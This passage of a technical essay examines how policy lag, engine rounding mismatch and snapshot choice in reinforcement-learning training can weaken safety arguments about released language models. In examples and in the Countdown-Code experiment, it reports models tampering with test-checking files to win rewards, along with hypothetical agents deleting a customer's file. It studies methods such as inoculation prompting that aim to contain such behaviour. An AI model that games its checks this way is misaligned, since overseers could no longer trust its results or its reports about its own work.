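- Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, a report on a 106-billion-parameter open-weight model, discard an answer if more than eight versions took part in writing it. As they describe it, the rule counts versions during writing, so it doesn't by itself limit the time an answer spends waiting.
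- *GLM-5* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes logging every version that contributed to an answer. The system discards the answer if the oldest of them is too many updates behind the trainer, which covers both parts of the lag.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a record for each token. An answer stays in if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh, but the stale tokens at its beginning have no effect on the update.

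The last rule keeps long answers that the other two would discard, but it can prevent a score from affecting the action it was given for. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file in its first thousand tokens, works for hours and then receives a low score for the deletion. If those first tokens are too old, the penalty lowers the probability of the later tokens but not of the deletion, even though the graders read the transcript and scored it correctly.

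*GLM-5* and the Solar report also describe a second check, which drops any token whose importance ratio is outside a set range. This check is more direct than counting updates because it measures how much the policy has changed on that token. But it covers only the tokens that the sampler wrote.

### When lag ruins a run

Song and colleagues tested how much lag training can have before it fails, without any special correction for the lag. They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition maths problems. The sampler received fresh weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the lag rose from zero to 7, 15 or 31 updates and then returned to zero. They tested each interval at four learning rates. The table gives the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

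| Learning rate, in units of 10⁻⁷ | Fresh weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 | stable | stable | 320 |

In the table's units, every run was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was 16 or less, and every run collapsed when it was 32 or more. A later run of the larger model was also stable at 25.6. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. This agrees with Song and colleagues' bound on the error from stale answers, which also grows with the lag multiplied by the learning rate.

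The time to collapse follows a different rule. In the first two models, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was 320 for every run that failed, whatever the interval. In a third model, Qwen3-8B, with fresh weights every 16 updates, it was 640. The agreement is exact partly because of rounding, since Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the arrival of a new snapshot. Most settings were run only once, though three repeats of the larger Llama model at the longest interval gave the same collapse times.

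The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which stale answers can push the weights further in the direction they have just moved. If the push is weak, random variation between batches outweighs it. If it is strong enough, the resulting drift persists through each refresh and continues at a roughly constant speed until the weights leave the region where the trainer's estimates are reliable. The theory depends on several assumptions about how the drift behaves, so the experiments are better evidence for the two rules.

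A developer could easily think a lower learning rate has prevented a collapse when it has only delayed it. When the model writing the answers received fresh weights every 32 updates, reducing the learning rate from 10 to 1 postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Reducing it further to 0.8 kept the run stable until the experiment ended, at about 1,400 updates. Over the first 300 updates, it was hard to tell from the reward curves which setting would fail.

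Other experiments found similar collapses, though not always at the times that Song and colleagues' rule would suggest. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths at fixed lags. Training was steady without lag, but at lags of 8, 16 and 32 it collapsed near steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. Longer lags therefore led to earlier collapse, whereas in the Llama runs the interval made no difference to the timing. The two experiments used different models, and the lag stayed constant in *GAC* but repeatedly returned to zero in the Llama runs. Song and colleagues' theory also allows the interval to affect the timing until the drift reaches full speed. The rule of 320 seems to be specific to the Llama runs rather than a constant that other developers could use.

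The third comparison, in *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The copy that wrote the training answers received fresh weights either after every update or after every eight, while the optimizer, data and reward stayed the same. In one such pair, the run with the shorter lag stayed near 0.30 on the test problems, while the run with the longer lag rose to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. A developer who compared the two when the longer-lag run peaked would have kept the run that later failed.

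The direction of consecutive updates may give earlier warning of a collapse than the reward does. Xu and colleagues found that these directions are nearly unrelated in healthy training. At a lag of 8, the updates began to point in the same direction around step 180, some 40 steps before the collapse. At a lag of 16, they did so around step 80, some 70 steps before. Song and colleagues measured the same signal and found it less reliable. Close to the stability limit, the signal in a run that later collapsed fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the time of the collapse. A rise in the signal is therefore informative, but a low signal doesn't show that a run is stable.

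### Runs that tolerated lag

There is also plenty of evidence that training with limited lag works. Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on 480 chips with the limit of eight versions. They describe the run as extremely stable, with rewards still rising when it ended. The finished model scored 90.8% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American maths competition. GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer had trained from the same base model, scored 84.6%. Changing the weights mid-answer cut the time each update took by more than half.

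Training with a small lag also works over long runs. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a lag of about four for 6,000 updates. The PipelineRL model reached 84.6% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with about 82% for an earlier model that started from the same weights and trained on more answers.

Some methods tolerate a much longer lag. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) varied the synchronization interval from 8 to 128 updates on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so answers were up to 127 updates behind. Accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. In the PipelineRL experiments, ordinary batch training was already unstable at 32 updates per batch and diverged at 64.

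Corrections can also make training work in settings where it otherwise fails. Xu and colleagues shrink the part of each update that repeats the direction of the previous one, and skip the update if the overlap is too large. At a lag of 16, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% on seven maths benchmarks with this correction, compared with 48.0% without a correction and 53.8% with no lag. Yang and colleagues tighten PPO's limit on the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. Their best combination scored 34.8% at a lag of eight and 35.8% at a lag of one. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of a problem.

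So a lag of eight can be harmless or ruin a training run. In early trials at that lag within one project, Senghaas and colleagues found that one training method collapsed and another did not. If a developer reports only the lag, an outsider can't judge whether the training was sound, because that also requires knowing the learning rate, the correction and the length of the run.

Most of these studies measured whether answers were correct, mostly in mathematics. A method that keeps maths scores intact can reasonably be expected to pass on most of what graders reward and penalize in other areas too. But a refusal that matters in one request out of 10,000 could change without moving any of these averages. In the Gibbs-Gap runs, accuracy held steady while the estimated KL divergence between the trainer and the policy that wrote the answers kept rising, which hints at how this might happen.

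### Which version the reward curve describes

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting the average reward of each batch. In the imaginary release, the point plotted for the update from version 108 to version 109 is the average score of version 100, which wrote the answers in that batch. The curve therefore shows how the sampler's average reward changes over the run.

Song and colleagues' fastest collapse is an extreme case. The sampler received new weights every 32 updates, and at the highest learning rate, the first new snapshot it received had already collapsed. All earlier rewards came from answers by version 0, the model before any training, so the reward curve could not have shown the collapse developing in the versions in between.

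The delay is often hours long. INTELLECT-3 took about 1,500 seconds per update, so eight updates took 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is tolerable if the worst outcome is a few hours of wasted computing, but less so if the developer relies on reading transcripts to stop a run in which an agent has started to attack its own test environment.

Lag also delays the correction of new bad habits. Suppose version 108 is training on answers written by version 100, and it has started editing tests as a side effect of rewards for finishing quickly. Version 100 did not do this, so the current batch contains no examples for the graders to penalize. They can penalize the habit only after the sampler has loaded a version that has it and that version's answers have passed through the queue. At a steady lag of eight, the penalty begins around version 116.

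The obvious remedy is to test the current version directly. Senghaas and colleagues ran their model on five benchmarks every 15 updates. A developer could also run safety tests at regular intervals, using fixed prompts so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model. With version records like those described for GLM-5 and Solar Open 2, an auditor who found a worrying passage in a training transcript could look up which snapshot produced it and test that snapshot for the same behavior.

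An unstable run can pass every test of the current version until shortly before it fails, so testing that version does not reveal whether the run is stable. To assess stability, Song and colleagues recommend trying several learning rates and intervals to find where training breaks down, then checking the chosen setting over the full length of the planned run. This takes computing time, and the checks have to start again for a new model or training setup.

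Another approach is to train on answers from the public product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, used a fully asynchronous system across several regions to train its model, according to its *Composer 2 technical report*. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company makes later improvements using answers from the version that customers are using. It trains on signals from the customers' reactions, tests the result for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. The short cycle keeps the answers fully or almost fully on-policy. The graded policy is also one that people have used, unlike the policy in a laboratory run. But customers receive each new version before anyone has graded its answers to real requests, so the tests before release have to catch anything that customers should never see. The approach is close to the low-stakes setting that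 Christiano describes, and it suits mistakes that a later version can correct.

### Answers written under a different prompt

Lag is a side effect that developers try to keep small, but in some methods they deliberately make the graded policy differ from the deployed one by changing the prompt. A language model gives different probabilities under different instructions, so one set of weights with two prompts behaves as two policies, and using the latest weights does not remove the difference.

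The best-known method is inoculation prompting, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits to 2025 papers by Wichers et al. and Tan et al. It is meant for training with flawed rewards, for example when a coding model can earn full marks by tampering with the tests. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly justifies the bad behavior, then removes it after training. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when the prompt calls for it, rather than in general.

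*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this in reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to write an expression into one file, and a second file checked it, but the model could also change the checking file. During training, every prompt ended with "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Both models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to exploit this loophole in nearly 100% of cases. When the experimenters removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared.

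Anyone who judged these models by their training transcripts would have concluded that they cheated habitually, and would have been wrong about how they behaved without the extra sentence. Training transcripts could just as easily make a model look better than it is without the sentence. The graders scored only the policy with the sentence, so the good behavior without it came from generalization, and no grade had confirmed it. The sentence is also ordinary enough that a customer might write something similar without meaning to invite cheating, and the experiment gives reason to fear that the model would then cheat. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and one kind of puzzle, so it is weak evidence either way.

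Recontextualization also changes the prompt between generating answers and training on them. For example, the sampler writes answers under an instruction not to cheat, and the trainer then computes the update as if the model had written them under an instruction that permits cheating. Because of the first instruction, the answers are mostly honest, so the update makes honest answers more likely when the prompt permits cheating.

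Developers use importance ratios to correct the unwanted mismatch in stale answers. Here the mismatch is deliberate, and fully correcting it would defeat its purpose. Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time when the prompt forbids it and 60% of the time when the prompt allows it. To turn answers from the first prompt into a fair sample for the second, the trainer would have to count each cheating answer 60/5 = 12 times and each honest one 40/95 ≈ 0.42 times. This would restore the 60% share of cheating that the developer was trying to keep out of the training data.

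| Method | Prompt when the sampler writes the graded answer | Prompt in the update | Prompt after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | plain | plain | plain |
| Inoculation prompting, as in *Countdown-Code* | invites cheating | invites cheating | plain |
| Recontextualization, in the example above | forbids cheating | permits cheating | plain |

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a related method, in which the prompt includes a label for the kind of evaluation. Inoculation prompting tries to stop the flawed part of the reward from affecting the model's behavior in deployment, whereas this method keeps a link between the two and uses the differences between labels to steer the model from what weak evaluation rewards toward what the developer wants. The paper reports only two small proof-of-concept experiments, so it is too early to say how well the steering works.

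With all three methods, the training grades describe a policy that the developer doesn't intend to release. The first premise requires grades from the plain prompt, which the developer can get by running the trained model without the special instruction and scoring its answers. For a model trained with inoculation prompting, it would also be sensible to score a third set of answers, from prompts that resemble the training instruction but that an innocent user might type.

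## One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Suppose the developer in the imaginary release eliminates policy lag by loading the newest weights into the sampler before every batch and making the trainer wait until all the answers are finished. Even with version 108 loaded in both, the training engine and the inference engine give the same token different probabilities. The second premise of the safety argument, that the update improves the policy that will run, can therefore still fail.

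Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the problem in a blog post that led several training libraries to add a correction. They compared the widely used inference engine vLLM with the training software FSDP. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0.

### Where the difference comes from

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for a number's scale (the exponent) and 7 for its digits (the mantissa). Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a longer format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

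FP16, an older 16-bit format with 10 mantissa bits and 5 exponent bits, gives 258 in either order. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that its three extra mantissa bits make it eight times as precise as BF16. But FP16 can't store numbers above about 66,000, while BF16 goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The two engines add in different orders because each uses kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, designed for its own job. An inference engine generates one token at a time, while a trainer processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Even a single engine can give different results for the same question. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that a change in batch size can make the chip divide a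 sum into different pieces. A chatbot's probabilities can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling.

Rounding has larger effects in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which of them processes the token, and every later layer then receives a different input. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the raw scores that two engines computed for candidate tokens. In a model without experts, the differences were about the size BF16 rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were equally small but a few were very large, and the large ones became more common as the engines chose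 different experts in more layers.

Zhong and colleagues give an example from an 8-billion-parameter model with no mixture-of-experts layers. In response to a competition maths problem, the inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". For the fourth word, the training engine gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by a line break, so it gave at most 44% to "that", the inference engine's top choice. The two engines gave similar probabilities for most of the other words.

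This pattern makes averages misleading. In one of their training runs, the mean difference between the engines' log-probabilities was small in every batch, but the largest difference was often close to 1, which means one engine assigned a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Some mismatches come from bookkeeping and are easier to fix. As Li, Zhou and Lan explain, a developer may let the sampler choose only among the most likely tokens, while the inference engine reports the probabilities from before that restriction. The trainer then works with probabilities that don't describe how the sampler chose. Software may also convert an answer's tokens to text, then split that text into different tokens when converting it back. The developer can avoid both problems by having the inference engine send the trainer the original tokens and the probabilities used to sample them.

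### A biased gradient and a deployment gap

Qi and colleagues separate two consequences of the mismatch. Write π(y) for the probability of an answer y under the training engine and μ(y) for its probability under the inference engine, with the same weights in both. To raise the average reward under π, the trainer needs the gradient

Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

But the answers come from the inference engine, so the trainer actually estimates

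Σ μ(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

This gradient is biased because it weights each answer by how often the inference engine generates it, which is the wrong weighting for improving π.

The deployment gap would remain even if the proportions were right:

weights that maximize Σ π(y) R(y) ≠ weights that maximize Σ μ(y) R(y).

Suppose the developer has two candidate sets of weights. Set A earns an average reward of 0.80 on the training engine and 0.76 on the inference engine, while set B earns 0.79 and 0.78. Flawless training would choose A, but users would be better off with B because the inference engine is the one that serves them. The same could happen with a safety score, and the trainer's calculation would not show it.

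### What reweighting can repair

The usual remedy is to multiply each answer's contribution to the update by its importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y). This cancels the μ in the biased gradient and leaves the right one. But as Li and Liu (2025) show, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, so developers limit the ratio to some maximum C, in one of two ways:

- Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above C with C.
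- Masked importance sampling drops anything whose ratio is above C.

If C = 2 and the training engine assigns an answer six times the probability that the inference engine does, truncation gives the answer double weight and masking drops it. Yao and colleagues proposed truncation for single tokens. A follow-up, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025), reports that truncation kept training stable even when the inference engine ran at lower numerical precision. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced masking for whole answers after four runs of a 14-billion-parameter model had collapsed, including runs in which the trainer used each batch for a single update. They list DeepSeek-V3.2 among the models whose developers adopted a variant.

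A fixed maximum treats every token alike, which Yu and colleagues consider a mistake. They measured the disagreement between engines in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and found that it had about the same spread for likely and unlikely tokens. But a given disagreement in log-odds moves the ratio a lot when the token is unlikely and hardly at all when it is nearly certain. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable for an unlikely token and a sign of a serious disagreement for a nearly certain one. Their calibrated importance sampling uses the cap

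1 + λ(1 − p),

where p is the token's probability under the training engine and λ is a constant, 2.3 in their main experiments. The cap is 2.15 for a token with a probability of 50% and 1.023 for one with 99%. On five sets of maths problems, a small mixture-of-experts model averaged 34.8% with this method, 31.4% with a fixed cap and 31.0% without any correction. The gains over no correction were smaller on two other models, at 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points.

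Masking and clipping also affect oversight directly, because a grade on a discarded token has no effect on the model. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run in which the company Fireworks trained the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exactly matching engines discarded no tokens and remained stable.

All these corrections aim to estimate the gradient of the average reward under π, so even a perfect one would only lead to the best weights for the training engine. They use the inference engine's probabilities to account for how the answers were sampled, but the update aims to increase the average reward under the training engine, not the inference engine. Reweighting can therefore remove the bias in the gradient without closing the deployment gap.

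The size of the gap in practice is harder to establish. Qi and colleagues built a test from 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time before training. Since the model could already solve every problem sometimes, a sound method should bring it close to 100%. Uncorrected training in BF16 peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncation for single tokens reached 82% and 88% before also collapsing. Masking whole answers prevented collapse and reached 95%. Training with FP16 on both engines reached 99%, and the model also scored higher on the 2024 AIME competition (39% compared with 34%).

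Qi and colleagues attribute the difference between the best BF16 run and the FP16 runs to the deployment gap, but it could also have arisen because masking whole answers made training slower and noisier. A cleaner test would score one finished set of weights on both engines. They did something similar before training, running an unchanged model in BF16, FP16 and the more precise 32-bit format FP32. The scores differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and no format was consistently best. The choice of format at release may therefore matter little for average maths scores, and the larger danger seems to be making thousands of training updates based on the wrong probabilities.

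### Training with the mismatch removed

To isolate that danger, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the FSDP trainer's bit for bit. The engine and the trainer run the same model code and kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. The team then trained models with VeXact and with ordinary vLLM, changing nothing else. They used each batch for only one update, so the sampling weights never lagged behind the training weights.

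With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME reward of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. This comparison is the best evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a training run, though all the training tasks were mathematical.

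Another experiment used the more common arrangement, in which PPO's limit on token probabilities applies and the trainer uses each batch for several updates. PPO requires the probability of each token under the older policy. Developers can have the trainer recompute this number or use the one the inference engine recorded when it generated the token. With VeXact the two numbers are identical, and the training reward of the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed around 0.93.

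With vLLM, both options failed. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With the recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Repeats with two other random seeds had similar results.

Recomputing the probabilities also hid the problem. Developers often track the KL divergence between the current policy and the older one as a warning sign. In the run with recomputed probabilities, this KL stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, close to its level in the healthy VeXact run, while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in the comparison came from the trainer, so the KL could not reflect a difference between the trainer and the inference engine.

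The run with recorded probabilities is more puzzling, because PPO had the correct probabilities for the policy that wrote the answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the updates increasingly fitted numerical quirks of the training engine, so improvements there did not carry over to vLLM. To check this, they looked at whether each update moved token probabilities in the intended direction, which is up for tokens from above-average answers and down for tokens from below-average ones. Over the first ten steps of training on school maths problems, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way when the sampler was vLLM, and none did when it was VeXact.

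This is the most direct measurement of the second premise. For about one token in six, the grade had the opposite of its intended effect on the policy that writes the answers. However, the figure reflects only the direction of each change, not its size, so many of the changes may have been too small to matter. It also comes from only ten steps with one small model.

Zhong and colleagues kept training with vLLM close to the VeXact run by combining truncation for single tokens with the rejection of whole answers that had too much accumulated mismatch. But they could recognize good settings because they had VeXact for comparison. A developer without such a reference has to find the thresholds by trial and error.

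### Why a small bias can grow

It may seem odd that rounding errors can do lasting harm, since errors in random directions should largely cancel. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Write s for ∇log π(token), the change in the weights that makes a token more likely, which statisticians call the token's score. The average update at any point in an answer then splits into two parts:

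average of R × s = (average R) × (average s) + covariance of R and s.

The covariance is the useful part because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other part, the drift, is zero when the sampler and trainer assign the same probabilities, because the average score is then exactly zero. If the probabilities differ, the drift moves the trainer toward the sampler whenever the average reward is positive, regardless of which tokens led to the reward.

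Suppose two tokens, A and B, always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine gives each a probability of 50%, but the inference engine has a bias that multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so it samples A 60% of the time. The drift pulls the trainer toward 60%. Once the trainer gets there, the inference engine loads the new weights and applies its bias again, which brings A to 69%, then to 77% in the next round. Real discrepancies are usually far smaller, but training repeats the cycle hundreds of times.

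Subtracting the mean reward of the batch would remove the drift in this example, but not in general. The expected advantage is still positive partway through a promising answer and negative after a mistake, so the drift persists exactly where there is something to learn. Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts the sampler's average score from each token's score, which makes the drift zero without importance ratios.

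In their experiments, training a 30-billion-parameter model without any correction remained stable for 800 steps and did as well as training with one, even when the sampler ran in slightly fewer bits. The corrections mattered only when the sampler lost more precision. Marek and Ryabinin struggled to find a natural mismatch severe enough to reveal differences between the best methods within a few hours of computing.

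Li, Zhou and Lan worked out why a method that handles rounding errors can fail with stale answers. For each token in an answer, they had the trainer compute a third probability, using its own arithmetic but the sampler's older weights. This splits the difference between trainer and sampler exactly:

ln(trainer, new weights) − ln(sampler) = [ln(trainer, new weights) − ln(trainer, old weights)] + [ln(trainer, old weights) − ln(sampler)].

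The first bracket is the policy lag, because only the weights differ. The second is the numerical discrepancy, because only the engine differs.

They then trained small models on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. One sampler had fresh weights but ran in the 8-bit format FP8, and its numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token. Another sampler ran in BF16 but kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, and its policy lag grew about a hundredfold. When they combined both conditions, the numerical discrepancy was the same size as before.

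The discrepancy depends on the engine's arithmetic, which training does not change, so it stays constant and biases every update by about the same amount. Once score centering has removed the drift, little harm remains. On long answers the discrepancy added up to 8.9 nats, but the remaining bias in the updates was no larger than the ordinary noise between batches. The policy lag, in contrast, comes from the trainer's own updates. Each biased update increases the lag, which biases the next update, in a feedback loop like the one Song and colleagues proposed.

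This difference shows in the accuracy of the smaller model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after 40 steps of training with a matching sampler.

| Correction | Accuracy with the FP8 sampler | Accuracy with the stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
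| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Importance sampling weakens the loop because its weights adjust to the lag, but it works only while the weights are fairly even. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, it failed once the effective sample size fell below half the number of tokens. By step 30, the KL divergence from a model trained on fresh answers was 152 times the usual divergence between two models trained on fresh answers. At step 40, accuracy was 0.5%.

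Li, Zhou and Lan's method centers the numerical discrepancy, weights the lag, and updates the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. In a small test, it reached 51.9% accuracy and took 113 seconds per step, compared with 57.6% and 50 seconds for ordinary training on fresh answers from an up-to-date sampler. The method needed only one sampler update per run, but it would be worthwhile only where waiting for fresh answers takes much longer than it did in this test.

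### Three explanations for the same collapse

Qi and colleagues blame the number format, and Zhong and colleagues blame the differences between engines. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the size of the updates matters more. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 300 of training, just as the mismatch between its engines began to rise sharply. Most importance-sampling corrections only postponed the collapse, and switching to FP16 did not prevent it. But with a tenth of the learning rate, the mismatch stayed small.

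Since such a low learning rate slows training from the start, they reduce it only when needed. By around step 100, the model's average answer had grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Their bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. They therefore treat the jump in length as a warning and halve the learning rate at regular intervals. The first halving comes at about 1.8 times the step at which the jump appeared. This stabilized training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The factor of 1.8 comes only from those two models, so other developers would have to check it.

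| Proposed cause | Result in its favor | Result that is hard to reconcile with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 prevented collapse in all of Qi and colleagues' comparisons | Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed |
| Size of the updates | a lower learning rate kept the mismatch small | Zhong and colleagues prevented collapse without changing the learning rate |
| Differences between engines | VeXact prevented collapse | Marek and Ryabinin trained for 800 steps with a mild mismatch and saw no harm |

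These results are compatible if a collapse needs both a mismatch and enough large updates to amplify it. Removing either would then prevent the collapse, so a remedy's success doesn't prove that its target was the only cause. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that FP16 helps less with mixture-of-experts models. On the three they trained, it improved average accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with no correction. A more precise format makes near-ties between experts less likely to flip but doesn't guarantee that the engines select the same expert.

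Zhang and colleagues' finding that the mismatch grows seems to contradict Li, Zhou and Lan, who found a constant numerical discrepancy. Lag can't explain the growth, because Zhang and colleagues used each batch for a single update. Longer answers explain part of it at most, since the jump in length came some 200 steps before the mismatch rose sharply. The most likely explanation is that Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments were too short to show the growth, as they stopped after 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long training can move the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. A developer shouldn't assume that a discrepancy measured at the start of a run will stay the same.

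### What closing the gap costs

Only remedies that make the two engines' probabilities agree can close the deployment gap. The easiest is to use FP16 for both training and inference. Qi and colleagues report no loss of speed, and common training software already supports the format. However, the trainer has to multiply very small gradients by a large factor so that they don't round to zero, and in very large models some values might exceed the format's range. Training in BF16 and running inference in FP32 also prevented collapse, but made inference nearly three times slower.

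Developers who want the speed of 8-bit inference can also train in 8-bit. According to LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), the mismatch between BF16 training and FP8 inference grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Using FP8 for both removes the part of the mismatch caused by the different formats.

Exact agreement takes more work. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers checked every kernel that vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan use to compute probabilities, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a KL divergence of exactly zero between the engines. The model earned a higher reward over 100 steps than one trained with mismatched kernels, but training was 2.4 times slower. The two engines also had separate copies of the model's code, so a small change to either could have broken the match.

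Jiang and the team behind the training library SkyRL released IsoExec in August 2026. It replaces those copies with one shared model definition and adds an execution contract, a file that lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the kernel, the number format for running totals and the order of additions. Software on each side checks that its engine follows the contract and refuses settings that nobody has shown to be safe, such as an untested number of chips. The engines then compare digital fingerprints of their contracts to confirm that they match.

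The two sets of probabilities are harder to match in some newer models, which use one algorithm to read text in parallel and another to write it token by token. The algorithms are mathematically equivalent but round differently. An earlier solution used the token-by-token algorithm for both, which made training two to five times slower. IsoExec includes a faster version that keeps the rounding the same.

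| Remedy | What it removes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated or masked importance sampling | most of the bias in the gradient | about 25% more training compute |
| FP16 on both engines | most rounding differences | a narrower range of numbers |
| BF16 training with FP32 inference | enough of the mismatch to prevent collapse in one test | inference nearly three times slower |
| Matching kernels in vLLM and TorchTitan | the whole numerical discrepancy | training 2.4 times slower |
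| IsoExec | all rounding differences that its contract covers | each step 25% slower |

In Jiang's test on a 35-billion-parameter model, a step took 1,534 seconds with IsoExec and about 1,225 without it. IsoExec did not meaningfully increase reward over the test's 50 steps. The test was too short to show whether IsoExec prevents the kind of collapse that Zhong and colleagues saw after step 280, but a developer who looks only at early rewards will see little reason to accept steps that take 25% longer.

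Using matching engines during training helps users only if the developer also serves the released model with the same engine and settings. A developer who trains with VeXact and then serves the model on ordinary vLLM reintroduces the mismatch at release. The training will have been sound, but users will get a slightly different policy from the one it improved.

### Which measurements cover the policy that will run

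Some evidence remains valid even if the second premise fails. The rewards in a training run come from answers that the inference engine generated, and so do benchmark scores if the developer runs the benchmarks on that engine. These numbers describe the policy that will run, at least for the version that the sampler had loaded. But the developer can no longer be sure that the next update will improve that policy.

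Measurements from the trainer alone can't restore that assurance. The loss, the gradient size and a KL divergence with recomputed probabilities all describe the training engine. They can show that an update was unusually large or that the trainer has become unstable. But they can also look normal while the inference engine gets worse, as they did for 700 steps in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

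Comparing the two engines' probabilities for the same tokens is more informative. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the difference between these probabilities grew before every collapse and stayed within bounds in stable runs. The developer should track the largest differences as well as the average, since a few tokens can account for most of the harm.

This comparison still uses only text that the sampler wrote, so it can miss a collapse, as the KL divergence did in the runs of Li, Zhou and Lan mentioned earlier. They trained three models with their method but without its refreshes, and two became less accurate than before training, with answers of only about 26 tokens. The problem became visible when the trained models wrote their own answers. About 90% of their KL divergence from the original model then came from tokens to which the original gave a probability below one in a thousand,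 compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

The experiments in which the mismatch ruined training all used maths or arithmetic puzzles, where a failure eventually shows up in the average reward, but a safety problem might not show up there. Suppose graders penalize an agent for editing its tests, and the update lowers the probability of an edit from 5% to 4% on the training engine but leaves it at 5% on the inference engine. The penalty would appear to have worked in the trainer's records, and the one-percentage-point difference would barely affect the average reward.

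The developer can check for this with the same method that produced the 17.3% figure. After an update, the inference engine loads the new weights and recomputes the probabilities of the answers that graders penalized. If the engine does not give those answers lower probabilities than before, the penalty has not had its intended effect on the policy that users will get. Rounding changes with the batch size, so the check should cover both a busy server and a quiet one. The developer also needs to sample new answers from the inference engine, since the update may have replaced the penalized behavior with another that no grader has seen.

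## Testing a snapshot that is not the released model

The third premise of the safety argument is that the developer's test results apply to the model it releases. The developer has to show this even if training improves the right policy. In the imaginary release, testers examine version 900, but the developer ships version 940. Outsiders usually learn about such gaps only from the system card, and developers differ in how precisely they state which version they tested for each result.

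### How developers identify the tested version

Anthropic took snapshots throughout training, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. The exceptions include several chemical and biological scores, which come from an earlier helpful-only version. That version has no harmlessness training, so it answers dangerous questions that the released model would refuse. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards, so the card also notes which of the two Anthropic tested.

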